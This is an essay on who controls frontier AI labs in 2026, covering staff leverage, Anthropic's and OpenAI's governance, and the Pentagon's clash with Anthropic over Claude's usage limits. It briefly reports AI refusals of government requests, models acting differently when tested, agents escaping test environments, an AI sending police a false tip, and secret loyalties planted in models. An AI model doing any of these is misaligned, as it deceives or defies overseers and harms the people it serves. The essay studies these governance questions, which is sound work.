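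How many staff OpenAI could lose depends on whether someone can check the agents' work, so a 46% success rate does not mean that it could lose 46% of them. If improving a model takes five tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, and nobody checks the results, all five succeed about 2% of the time. But if one competent person can spot each failure and tell an agent to try again, finishing all five takes about 11 attempts on average. Agents are cheap enough to make those extra attempts acceptable, unless they keep failing at the same step for the same reason. The laboratory then depends on a few people who can judge results and much less on the many who used to produce them.

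Similarly, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) stated that people still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what its agents produced was high-level planning. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the preceding months. Meanwhile, several teams that used to help colleagues with broken experiments had fewer people come to them, and one stopped holding its sessions.

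Researchers seem to sense that they are becoming easier to replace. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Interviewees still complained about the agents' judgement. They said the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, had come from people, but that AI had helped produce key insights for its successor. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

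Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes the best agents' poor performance on research questions without a clear goal as an unresolved bottleneck. It leaves open whether AI would have to overcome this weakness before it could improve itself rapidly.

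A walkout on the scale that OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023 would probably still stop research at a leading laboratory. Smaller walkouts will lose their force sooner. If a laboratory with 770 employees needs 400 of them to keep going, a walkout by 371 would stop it. If AI agents reduce the number needed to 40, a walkout would have to include 731 people, six more than the 725 known to have signed the 2023 letter threatening to leave OpenAI. The 45 who had not signed would then have been enough to keep OpenAI running, provided they had the right skills. An executive who foresaw a revolt could keep the laboratory running by choosing the 40 essential staff for their loyalty and paying them well.

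A walkout by one team might achieve even less. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Computing power devoted to models of that class fell by 59% in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Management imposed the restrictions and the researchers cooperated, so this was not a strike, but it suggests that a laboratory can quickly put its machines to other uses when one group stops work on a model.

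Leverage is also uneven among staff. AI agents are good at monitoring training runs, where an employee might notice someone giving a model a secret loyalty, but bad at writing the complex code that keeps finished models running. The engineers who write this code may therefore keep their leverage longer than the people best placed to discover a plot. If the two groups do not talk to each other, the engineers who could stop the lab may not learn of the plot.

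A winning group would also need people for work other than research. Once a laboratory has an AI strong enough to give it a decisive advantage, its leader may not care if progress stops for six months, as long as the existing system keeps working. A walkout would then have to shut down the system itself, which would take the people who run the data centres, many of whom work for cloud companies. These workers did not sign the 2023 letter, and nobody has published comparable figures on how soon AI could replace them.

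OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 16 months after it published the November figures. It could miss that date, or the system could still need many people to supervise it. Staff who want a lasting say in how the company uses its AI would be unwise to count on either.

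## Do written rules decide who commands?

As AI agents take over more of the work, staff will be less able to stop a laboratory by walking out, and more will depend on what its charter and contracts allow. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman but failed to keep him out. OpenAI has since rebuilt its structure, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public under an unusual structure of its own. In both companies, people outside management have some power to stop it. At Meta, SpaceX and Google DeepMind, a dominant founder or a parent company can overrule almost everyone else.

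### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and a stated purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its flotation, sets out five classes of share:

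| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors (four of seven) |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the other three directors |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | The same matters, with the remaining 49.9% |
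| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

Only classes A and N carry a financial stake. Together, the trust and the founders choose all the directors, but Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that their powers apply to different votes and can't be combined. The founders' 50.1% does not help them elect the trust's four directors, and the trust has no say in ordinary shareholder votes.

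The founders vote their special share by a majority of those who still belong to the company that holds it. While all seven remain, a majority is four. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, are siblings and would need two of the others. As founders leave, fewer people are needed for a majority. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the share disappears only after the number of founders has been below three for 90 days. With three left, two people, possibly the Amodeis, could cast 50.1% of the votes.

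If the founders deadlock, the special share follows the public vote. They would still have some influence over that vote, because each also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. By Lichtenberg's figures, they own about a tenth of the company between them. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2%, but the special share would keep its 50.1%.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, they serve one-year terms, elect their own successors and have no financial interest in the company. Only one of the original five, the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still a trustee in October 2026. The others were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. One seat was empty. Letting trustees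 elect their successors makes it harder for the founders to pack the trust, but it also makes it hard for anyone outside to replace trustees who neglect their job. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The trust's designers wanted a way to correct it if it worked badly. They expected the trustees to agree on most changes with the board or the other shareholders, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the required supermajority grows over time, as the company's technology becomes more powerful. When loops examined the company's charter in October 2026, it did not contain this shareholder override. The details were presumably in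 the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The employees could therefore decide a dispute between the founders and the trust, and they might well side with the founders, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Similar support at Anthropic could leave the trustees unable to use their power when they wanted to.

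But a vote also gives employees some influence that doesn't depend on anyone needing their labour, so it could outlast their power to strike. The vote would be worth much less if only current employees could vote and the company had replaced most of them with AI, because management would have chosen the few who were left.

The documents are vague about who decides whether to release a model. Popular AI notes that the prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Frazier had seen nothing that explicitly required management to defer to the board on release decisions. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement on whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability. In April 2026, Anthropic changed the policy to give the trust regular briefings, the right to request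 outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and the power to approve the reviewers. These changes let the trustees learn more but do not let them veto a release.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, described the trust as able to block important decisions, on terms Anthropic had not disclosed. The charter that loops examined supports a weaker claim, that the company had to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and that the trust could then try to prevent them through its directors.

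Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model and the board's safety and risk committee objects. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who both hold trust seats. The chief executive can probably go ahead unless the full board forbids it. If the three directors the founders elect support the release, the objectors need the votes of both other trust directors. If each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the objectors win 64% of the time. If the seat that was vacant in October is still empty, they can at best tie, and the charter in force before the flotation let the chief executive break ties.

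On paper, the trustees have the last word unless the founders and employees combine to overrule them. The trustees could respond by filling the seat or replacing a director, and the board could then vote again, but by then customers might have been using the model for weeks.

### OpenAI's foundation

Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the business, a stake the other shareholders could easily outvote in an ordinary company. But Stokel-Walker reports that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation keeps the authority to appoint and remove every director.

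The stake also gives the foundation a reason to hesitate before halting a release. If a halt reduced OpenAI's value by $100 billion, the foundation would lose $26 billion, while Anthropic's trust would lose nothing in the same position. Even a selfless director might weigh that loss against an uncertain danger, since the foundation could spend the money on charity.

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, considers the agreement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the foundation mainly handing out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, which Aprill said makes it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

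There are two partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, joined that board in September 2026 and is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can therefore follow what the company's directors do and vote at the foundation on whether to keep them. He was also one of Anthropic's first five trustees, which suggests that the pool of people both companies consider suitable is small.

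A dispute over a release at OpenAI would begin with an internal Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the model and recommends safeguards. Altman or a delegate then decides whether the model is safe enough. Kolter's committee can still halt the release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. If Altman ignored the committee, the foundation could replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him.

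A majority of the foundation's board therefore has the final say. But boards can usually change the membership of their committees, so a majority that favoured the release might replace the objectors instead. And when the same people sit on both boards, an appeal from one to the other provides little independent review.

Anthropic explains that in ordinary corporate law, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. It has no equivalent of the attorney general, a public official who can hold OpenAI to its agreement. But an attorney general can also agree to weaker terms. One critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask for them if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price.

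Private lawsuits can be too slow to prevent a change. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its non-profit mission, and the company completed its restructuring in 2025 while the case was pending.

Fortune also describes a paper that ranks Anthropic's design above OpenAI's, even though a supermajority of investors can terminate Anthropic's trust. The choice is close because OpenAI's foundation has stronger powers, but Anthropic's trustees have less to lose by using theirs.

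### Control by one founder or a parent company

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg would settle a dispute over who commands superintelligence, because he holds about 60% of the votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Safety staff could appeal to the executives and then to the directors, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace any director who agrees with them. Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic and needs three other founders to agree before he can use their joint 50.1% of the votes.

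Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, grouped Musk's AI company, xAI, with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose unusual structures reflected concerns about AI safety. By June 2026, Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had absorbed xAI. SpaceX's share classes give Musk significant voting power, so he now holds a position close to the one OpenAI's other founders refused him in 2017. Gadinis (2026) adds that xAI relies heavily on advertising and that a less constrained chatbot is more engaging. Anyone at xAI who objected to a release would probably have to persuade Musk, who stood to lose money by agreeing.

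At Google DeepMind, the objector might be the head of the laboratory, Demis Hassabis. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind later tried and failed to win autonomy. If Hassabis opposed a release that Google wanted, Google could order the release anyway or replace him. He could resign and take colleagues with him, but any senior employee could do that.

Control by one person has some advantages. A worried owner can stop a release in an afternoon, without persuading a board or fearing a shareholder revolt. There is also little doubt about who is in charge, so factions have less to fight over. But the rules protect nobody from the owner, who already legally holds the power that a plotter elsewhere would have to seize. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Such a committee would achieve little in a company where one person can replace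 its members, unless the law also protected their seats.

### Having a veto and being able to use it

Directors can't object to something they have never heard of. Gadinis points to five decades of corporate scandals, including Enron and FTX, in which insiders knew of the trouble well before outsiders did. With AI, even honest executives might not know what they ought to report. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring does not cover all deployments, and that the company may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

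Trustees and directors also have other jobs. Shah runs a global health organisation, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees depend on briefings that management writes and reviewers that management proposes. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept outside evaluators working inside the company. These evaluators could give the trustees another source of information, provided they reported directly to the trustees.

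The trustees may not act quickly either. Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's board seats in May 2026, and the seat was still vacant in early October. Five months may be a reasonable time to find a good director, but an executive could deploy a model in a day.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the trust has to act against people with enormous incentives, and that its founding agreement could easily leave it too weak to do so, even if nobody intended that. The title goes too far, because the trust has put several directors on the board. But choosing directors whom the founders also like is a weak test of the trust's power. A better test would be whether the staff obeyed if the trustees overruled the founders on something important.

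An AI trained to respect the company's official process, as Claude is, could back up a veto only if it knew what that process was. If the company's documents don't specify who approves a release, both sides in a dispute could claim to be following them, and the AI would have to choose between two interpretations or stop work.

### What a legal veto can achieve

Even a rule that can be broken can be useful, because it can give directors who want to refuse a takeover the legal right to do so. In July 2026, a Delaware court held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that directors of traditional corporations must focus only on shareholders' wealth, while those of public benefit corporations must balance it with other interests. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Gadinis gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that the directors'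 duty to shareholders required them to accept it, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. The board of a public benefit corporation would have had more freedom to refuse. That freedom could matter if a rich faction tried to buy command of a laboratory.

Rules can also delay a change of control. KSL reports that once the founders' special share is gone, Anthropic's directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size. With seven seats, someone who won every contest would still have to wait until the second annual election for a majority. If someone who didn't share the company's mission gained the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions, but experts told ABC News that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. The election timetable would probably be a bigger obstacle than the mission to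 a newcomer seeking control.

A clear rule also makes a power grab easier to recognise. Colleagues who see only a reorganisation may each wait for somebody else to object. If a chief executive openly ignores a written veto, colleagues all learn of it at the same time, and engineers, banks and cloud companies can point to the document when they refuse to help. This works best if the people using the veto explain why. OpenAI's directors did not explain themselves in 2023, and most of the staff turned against them.

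A plotter bound by such rules has to win over more people. Amodei would need the support of three other founders and the employees to remove the trust's check legally, while Zuckerberg faces no such check.

In spring 2026, Anthropic released its most capable model, Mythos, only selectively. According to Gadinis, the founders' letter in the prospectus describes this kind of restraint as "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". But there is no sign that the trust had to force the decision on them. The decision is good evidence of the founders' intentions at the time, but it doesn't show that anyone could stop them if those intentions changed.

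The value of a delay depends on how long a power grab takes. If a chief executive needs a year to replace the engineers, guards and officials who might resist, a rule that delays the takeover by three months gives others a chance to react. If a new model makes the takeover possible in a weekend, the trustees may not have time to meet. Even a prompt court order needs somebody to enforce it, and the police and the army answer to a government that may want the AI for itself.

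## Can a government take command, and which part of it would?

In 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic give up its say over how the armed forces used Claude. The dispute is the best evidence so far of what a state can force an AI company to do, although nobody had superintelligence at the time and the Pentagon could buy AI from several other companies.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Most public information about what followed comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department used Claude Gov, a version with looser terms than the commercial one. Those terms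 allowed officials to analyse foreign intelligence or carry out offensive cyber operations, for example, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without a human deciding each time.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. For instance, US agencies have bought phone-location data from brokers without a warrant, and AI could turn such records into a profile of almost everyone, which a promise to obey the law would not prevent. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

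Emil Michael, the research chief who negotiated for the Pentagon, thought Anthropic was trying to constrain the military beyond what the law required. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception. Waiting for a supplier to answer the phone during an attack would be dangerous, although a ban with exceptions is more flexible than one without.

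On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from other agencies and from military contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Although the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential, they worked reasonably well together as bargaining tools, because Anthropic stood to lose either its customers or its right to refuse.

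Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Both allowed up to six months for the change, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime.

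In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief that these were separate designations. It challenged them in separate courts, which disagreed on nearly everything.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law that Congress passed after warnings in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
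| Decision | 27 August: Judge Rita Lin struck the designation down | 25 September: two of three appeal judges upheld it |
| Was there a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic could not respond beforehand | Yes, Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to object |

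The law in the San Francisco case is about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mention foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". To treat Anthropic as such an adversary, the Pentagon relied on a four-page memo in which Michael warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a battle.

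Government lawyers later backed away from that claim. Anthropic cannot see what officials ask Claude, and it cannot change or shut down a model after delivering it. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote "we are very close here". Lin noted this and concluded that officials did not really expect sabotage. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but not that it could order everyone else to boycott one.

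The judges in Washington were more worried about how Anthropic had designed Claude than about sabotage. They noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought it was the job of the president and the defence secretary to balance such risks.

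The evidence for this fear is thin. In the San Francisco case, the government relied on refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but that agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. But an AI that has learned to refuse some orders could refuse one it should obey, and in a battle people could die as a result. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

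The third judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented over the law's definition of a supply chain risk. She presumably thought it did not cover a company that openly insisted on its own terms. She had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,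 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it. Because of Lin's ruling, the Pentagon cannot stop contractors from using Claude for other work, and Trump's government-wide ban is not in force. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

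### What each side could withhold

The Pentagon had more command over Claude than the quarrel suggests. Anthropic's ban on the two uses was only a contract term, and the company had no technical means of enforcing it. An official might have broken it unnoticed, unless Claude itself refused. But the Pentagon had no legal right to use Claude as it liked, and no say in how Anthropic trained the next model.

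A laboratory's main leverage over a government is its next model. A government that breaks with its supplier keeps the models it already has, but they do not improve. If the best models doubled in some useful ability every four months, then after a year a ministry with the old model would have an eighth of the ability that others could buy.

A government can get around a company's refusal by changing suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who would never claim a veto over it, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. When several companies sell similar systems, officials can punish one as a warning to the others and have little need to seize any of them. A laboratory with a decisive lead could refuse without losing the business to a competitor, but officials would then have a much stronger reason to use force.

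The companies' staff were less divided than their employers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. If officials seized one laboratory, they could not count on finding willing replacements for its staff at another.

### Four ways to control a laboratory

A contract is the simplest tool, but it gives the government only what the company agrees to. Ending the contract frees the government from unwelcome terms but doesn't give it the AI. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the Pentagon could have wound down its arrangement with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels but invoked a rarely used law instead.

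The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, goes further by letting the president make companies put the government's orders ahead of other customers'. Hegseth threatened to use it to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, but it is unclear whether the law allows that. Federal rules normally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't make the product, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that the two bans were regular terms. The government could have replied that it wanted an existing product for national defence, which is what the law is for.

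The government would have a harder case to make if it wanted a new model that didn't refuse certain requests, because that would require research. A court can more easily make a company hand over a file than make researchers do good work. Engineers who disapproved could resign, or work slowly and blame the difficulty of the task.

Export controls let the government prohibit a company from sending certain chips or technology abroad without a licence. Letting a foreign national see controlled technology inside the United States can also count as an export. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, found that a large fraction of researchers at leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals. Strict controls on a model could therefore bar many of a laboratory's own researchers from working on it. That threat would frighten a laboratory,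 but carrying it out would damage the research the government wanted, and some of the excluded researchers might take their knowledge to China.

Nationalisation would give the government the weights, the offices and any machines the company owned. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not seize them without authority from Congress, and the mills went back to their owners. The owners of a nationalised laboratory would also be entitled to compensation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic saw a path to a value of more than $2 trillion, so Congress might have to pay that much for one company.

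Buying shares would be cheaper but might not give a government command. A government that bought every ordinary share in Anthropic would still have to deal with the founders and the trust, who choose the directors through their special shares. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman has floated giving the US government 5% of OpenAI through a public investment fund. This would entitle the public to a share of the profits but would not let an official give orders to the company's AI.

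Harris and Harris spent a year studying how a national superintelligence project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They leave open whether the government would nationalise the laboratories or hire them to support its own research. But they argue that such a project needs a new data centre with security designed in from the start, because existing supply chains and laboratories are too exposed to Chinese spies and saboteurs.

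Who owns the data centre might matter more than who owns the company. A government that built the site, chose the guards and controlled the electricity could let several companies' researchers work there and shut any of them out. It would have much of an owner's practical power without buying the companies' shares. But Harris and Harris warn that such facilities take years to build, while the government will probably recognise the need for a project suddenly. In an emergency, officials would have to use the cloud companies' existing data centres and staff.

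### How much officials know

Officials could take over a laboratory at the right time only if they knew what it had built. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". Some laboratories tried to stop their staff from talking to officials. US agencies are also not allowed to spy on American companies, a restriction China does not share. Harris and Harris conclude that the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the American government.

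The US government has since asked for earlier access to models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order encouraging developers of advanced AI to give the government, and certain operators of critical infrastructure, 30 days of access to a model before its release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Companies can decline. The 30 days are counted back from the release, so the period would never begin if a laboratory kept its best model for internal use.

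### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name covers everything from chatbots and image recognition to more advanced systems, so its use does not mean that anyone had built AI far beyond the best humans. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. Existing regulations stay the same unless Congress changes them. If Congress adopted the wider meaning, a later law on "super intelligence" could apply to almost any software company, which would make it harder to write strict controls for the few dangerous systems.

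On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions possible future laws but contains no penalties or timetable. Amodei said it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, thought the companies were already accepting responsibility.

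The accord does not change who is in command. It asks companies' boards to watch their executives, but some boards would struggle to overrule them. Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of the data centres the signatories depend on, attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord was more significant politically, because Trump and Amodei both signed it seven months after Trump had called Anthropic's leaders "nut jobs".

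Within a week, Trump had also named the leaders of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that it has no statutory authority, no budget and no place in the structure of government. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The four leaders kept their other jobs:

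| Leader | Main job | What that job adds | Earlier dealings with AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Knowledge from the spy agencies | Those agencies are customers of the companies |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Power to demand documents and sue | Is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon research chief | Influence over military technology | Wrote the memo that called Anthropic hostile |
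| Scott Kupor | Federal personnel director | Influence over hiring experts | His agency blocked Claude on 27 February |

Ferguson's investigation is about AI agents that escaped from their testing environments, and it also covers METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The investigation gives companies a reason not to tell the Force about accidents, since one of its leaders may use what they say against them. But if they keep quiet, the government learns less about the systems it may one day have to take over.

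The conflict soon became practical when Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and had interacted improperly with government websites. The Force responded that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional" for companies. VandeHei and Allen call this a striking claim of federal authority, only weeks after Trump endorsed a voluntary system.

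The Force has no power to punish a company that ignores it, so the threat depends on what its leaders can do in their other jobs. Ferguson could sue, and Michael could recommend buying from another company. Each would need a legal basis and a reason to cooperate. If a measure required all four offices and each independently had an 80% chance of cooperating, there would be only a 41% chance that all four would. The president can improve those odds by giving an order, but that would put the president in command, with the Force as advisers.

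### Who can overrule whom

Trump's order of 27 February unintentionally tested whether agencies obey the president on AI. Within about a week, at least ten had begun to drop Claude, and the Treasury had already finished. They included the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress designed to be independent of the president. There is little sign that any agency asked whether the order was lawful before complying, and Lin later ruled that much of it wasn't.

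Agencies became less obedient when Anthropic had something they wanted. In April it announced Mythos, which was exceptionally good at finding software flaws. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA soon began deploying it, and the White House budget office worked on rules that would let other agencies do the same. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so one part of Hegseth's department was adopting Anthropic's newest model while another was removing its older ones. A preliminary ruling by Lin in March may have made it easier for agencies to adopt Mythos, but senior White House officials also talked to Amodei on 17 April about working together on the model.

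The National Security Agency is also subject to an older rivalry between the intelligence chief and the Pentagon. Clayton coordinates American intelligence, but the agency is one of several large intelligence agencies that belong to the Pentagon and take orders from Hegseth. If an advanced AI arrived there, both men could claim it. Michael helps lead a body that answers to the White House, but he also works for Hegseth, who is not among its leaders. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) suggests that Clayton has the largest role, but his title does not let him dismiss the other three.

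It is unclear who runs some of the Pentagon's existing AI. The office that made the original $200 million agreement is now the Super Intelligence Office. In November it removed most of its leaders' names from its website, and spokespeople would not say who was in charge of Maven, the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence, which Palantir built. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, quotes a former Pentagon official, Savan Kong, who called reorganising normal but said that who runs Maven "isn't a minor detail". An anonymous source told Vincent that several other senior posts were empty. Vacancies like these may be temporary, but they would make it easier for an ambitious official to give orders that others were unsure how to refuse.

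The president can settle most of these disputes because he has the legal right to overrule nearly all of the factions. He can dismiss Hegseth, Clayton, Michael and Kupor, and can replace Ferguson as chairman of the trade commission with another of its members. A company like Anthropic may have fewer factions, but its founders, trust and cloud suppliers have no common superior.

Congress is the main exception. It could give the Force legal powers, require companies to let inspectors in, or prohibit the two uses that Anthropic objected to. An earlier ban on those uses would have removed much of the reason for the quarrel. Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so 34 senators could block such a law if the president opposed it. Congress can refuse money more easily, because that requires no new law. A president who wanted to build a national data centre or buy a laboratory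 would probably have to ask Congress for the money first.

Courts can also stop a president, but rarely at once. Anthropic filed both of its cases on 9 March, and Lin issued her preliminary ruling 17 days later. The court in Washington took 200 days to decide, even though it had agreed to hurry. In April it had refused to suspend the designation in the meantime, because it did not want judges to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Officials who seized a laboratory would very likely say that there was an emergency, and they might control it for several months before a final ruling. The Supreme Court decided the steel case in eight weeks, and Truman gave the mills back. A president who had controlled a superintelligence for that long might have enough power to defy the ruling.

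### Force against knowledge

A government that tried to take over the leading AI laboratory might succeed, because it has soldiers, courts tend to defer to it on national security, and it can put pressure on companies through their need for permits, customers and electricity. But it might seize the building without gaining control of the AI. The people who understood the system could be gone or unwilling to help, and officials from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the White House could be arguing over who should give the orders.

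The events of 2026 fit both, because they involved different kinds of power. The government could hurt Anthropic badly and almost immediately, but it could not make the company agree, and within two months parts of the government were asking for Anthropic's next model. Force is probably enough to stop a laboratory, but a state that wants to use the laboratory's AI and keep it ahead of foreign rivals needs help from people it cannot easily replace.

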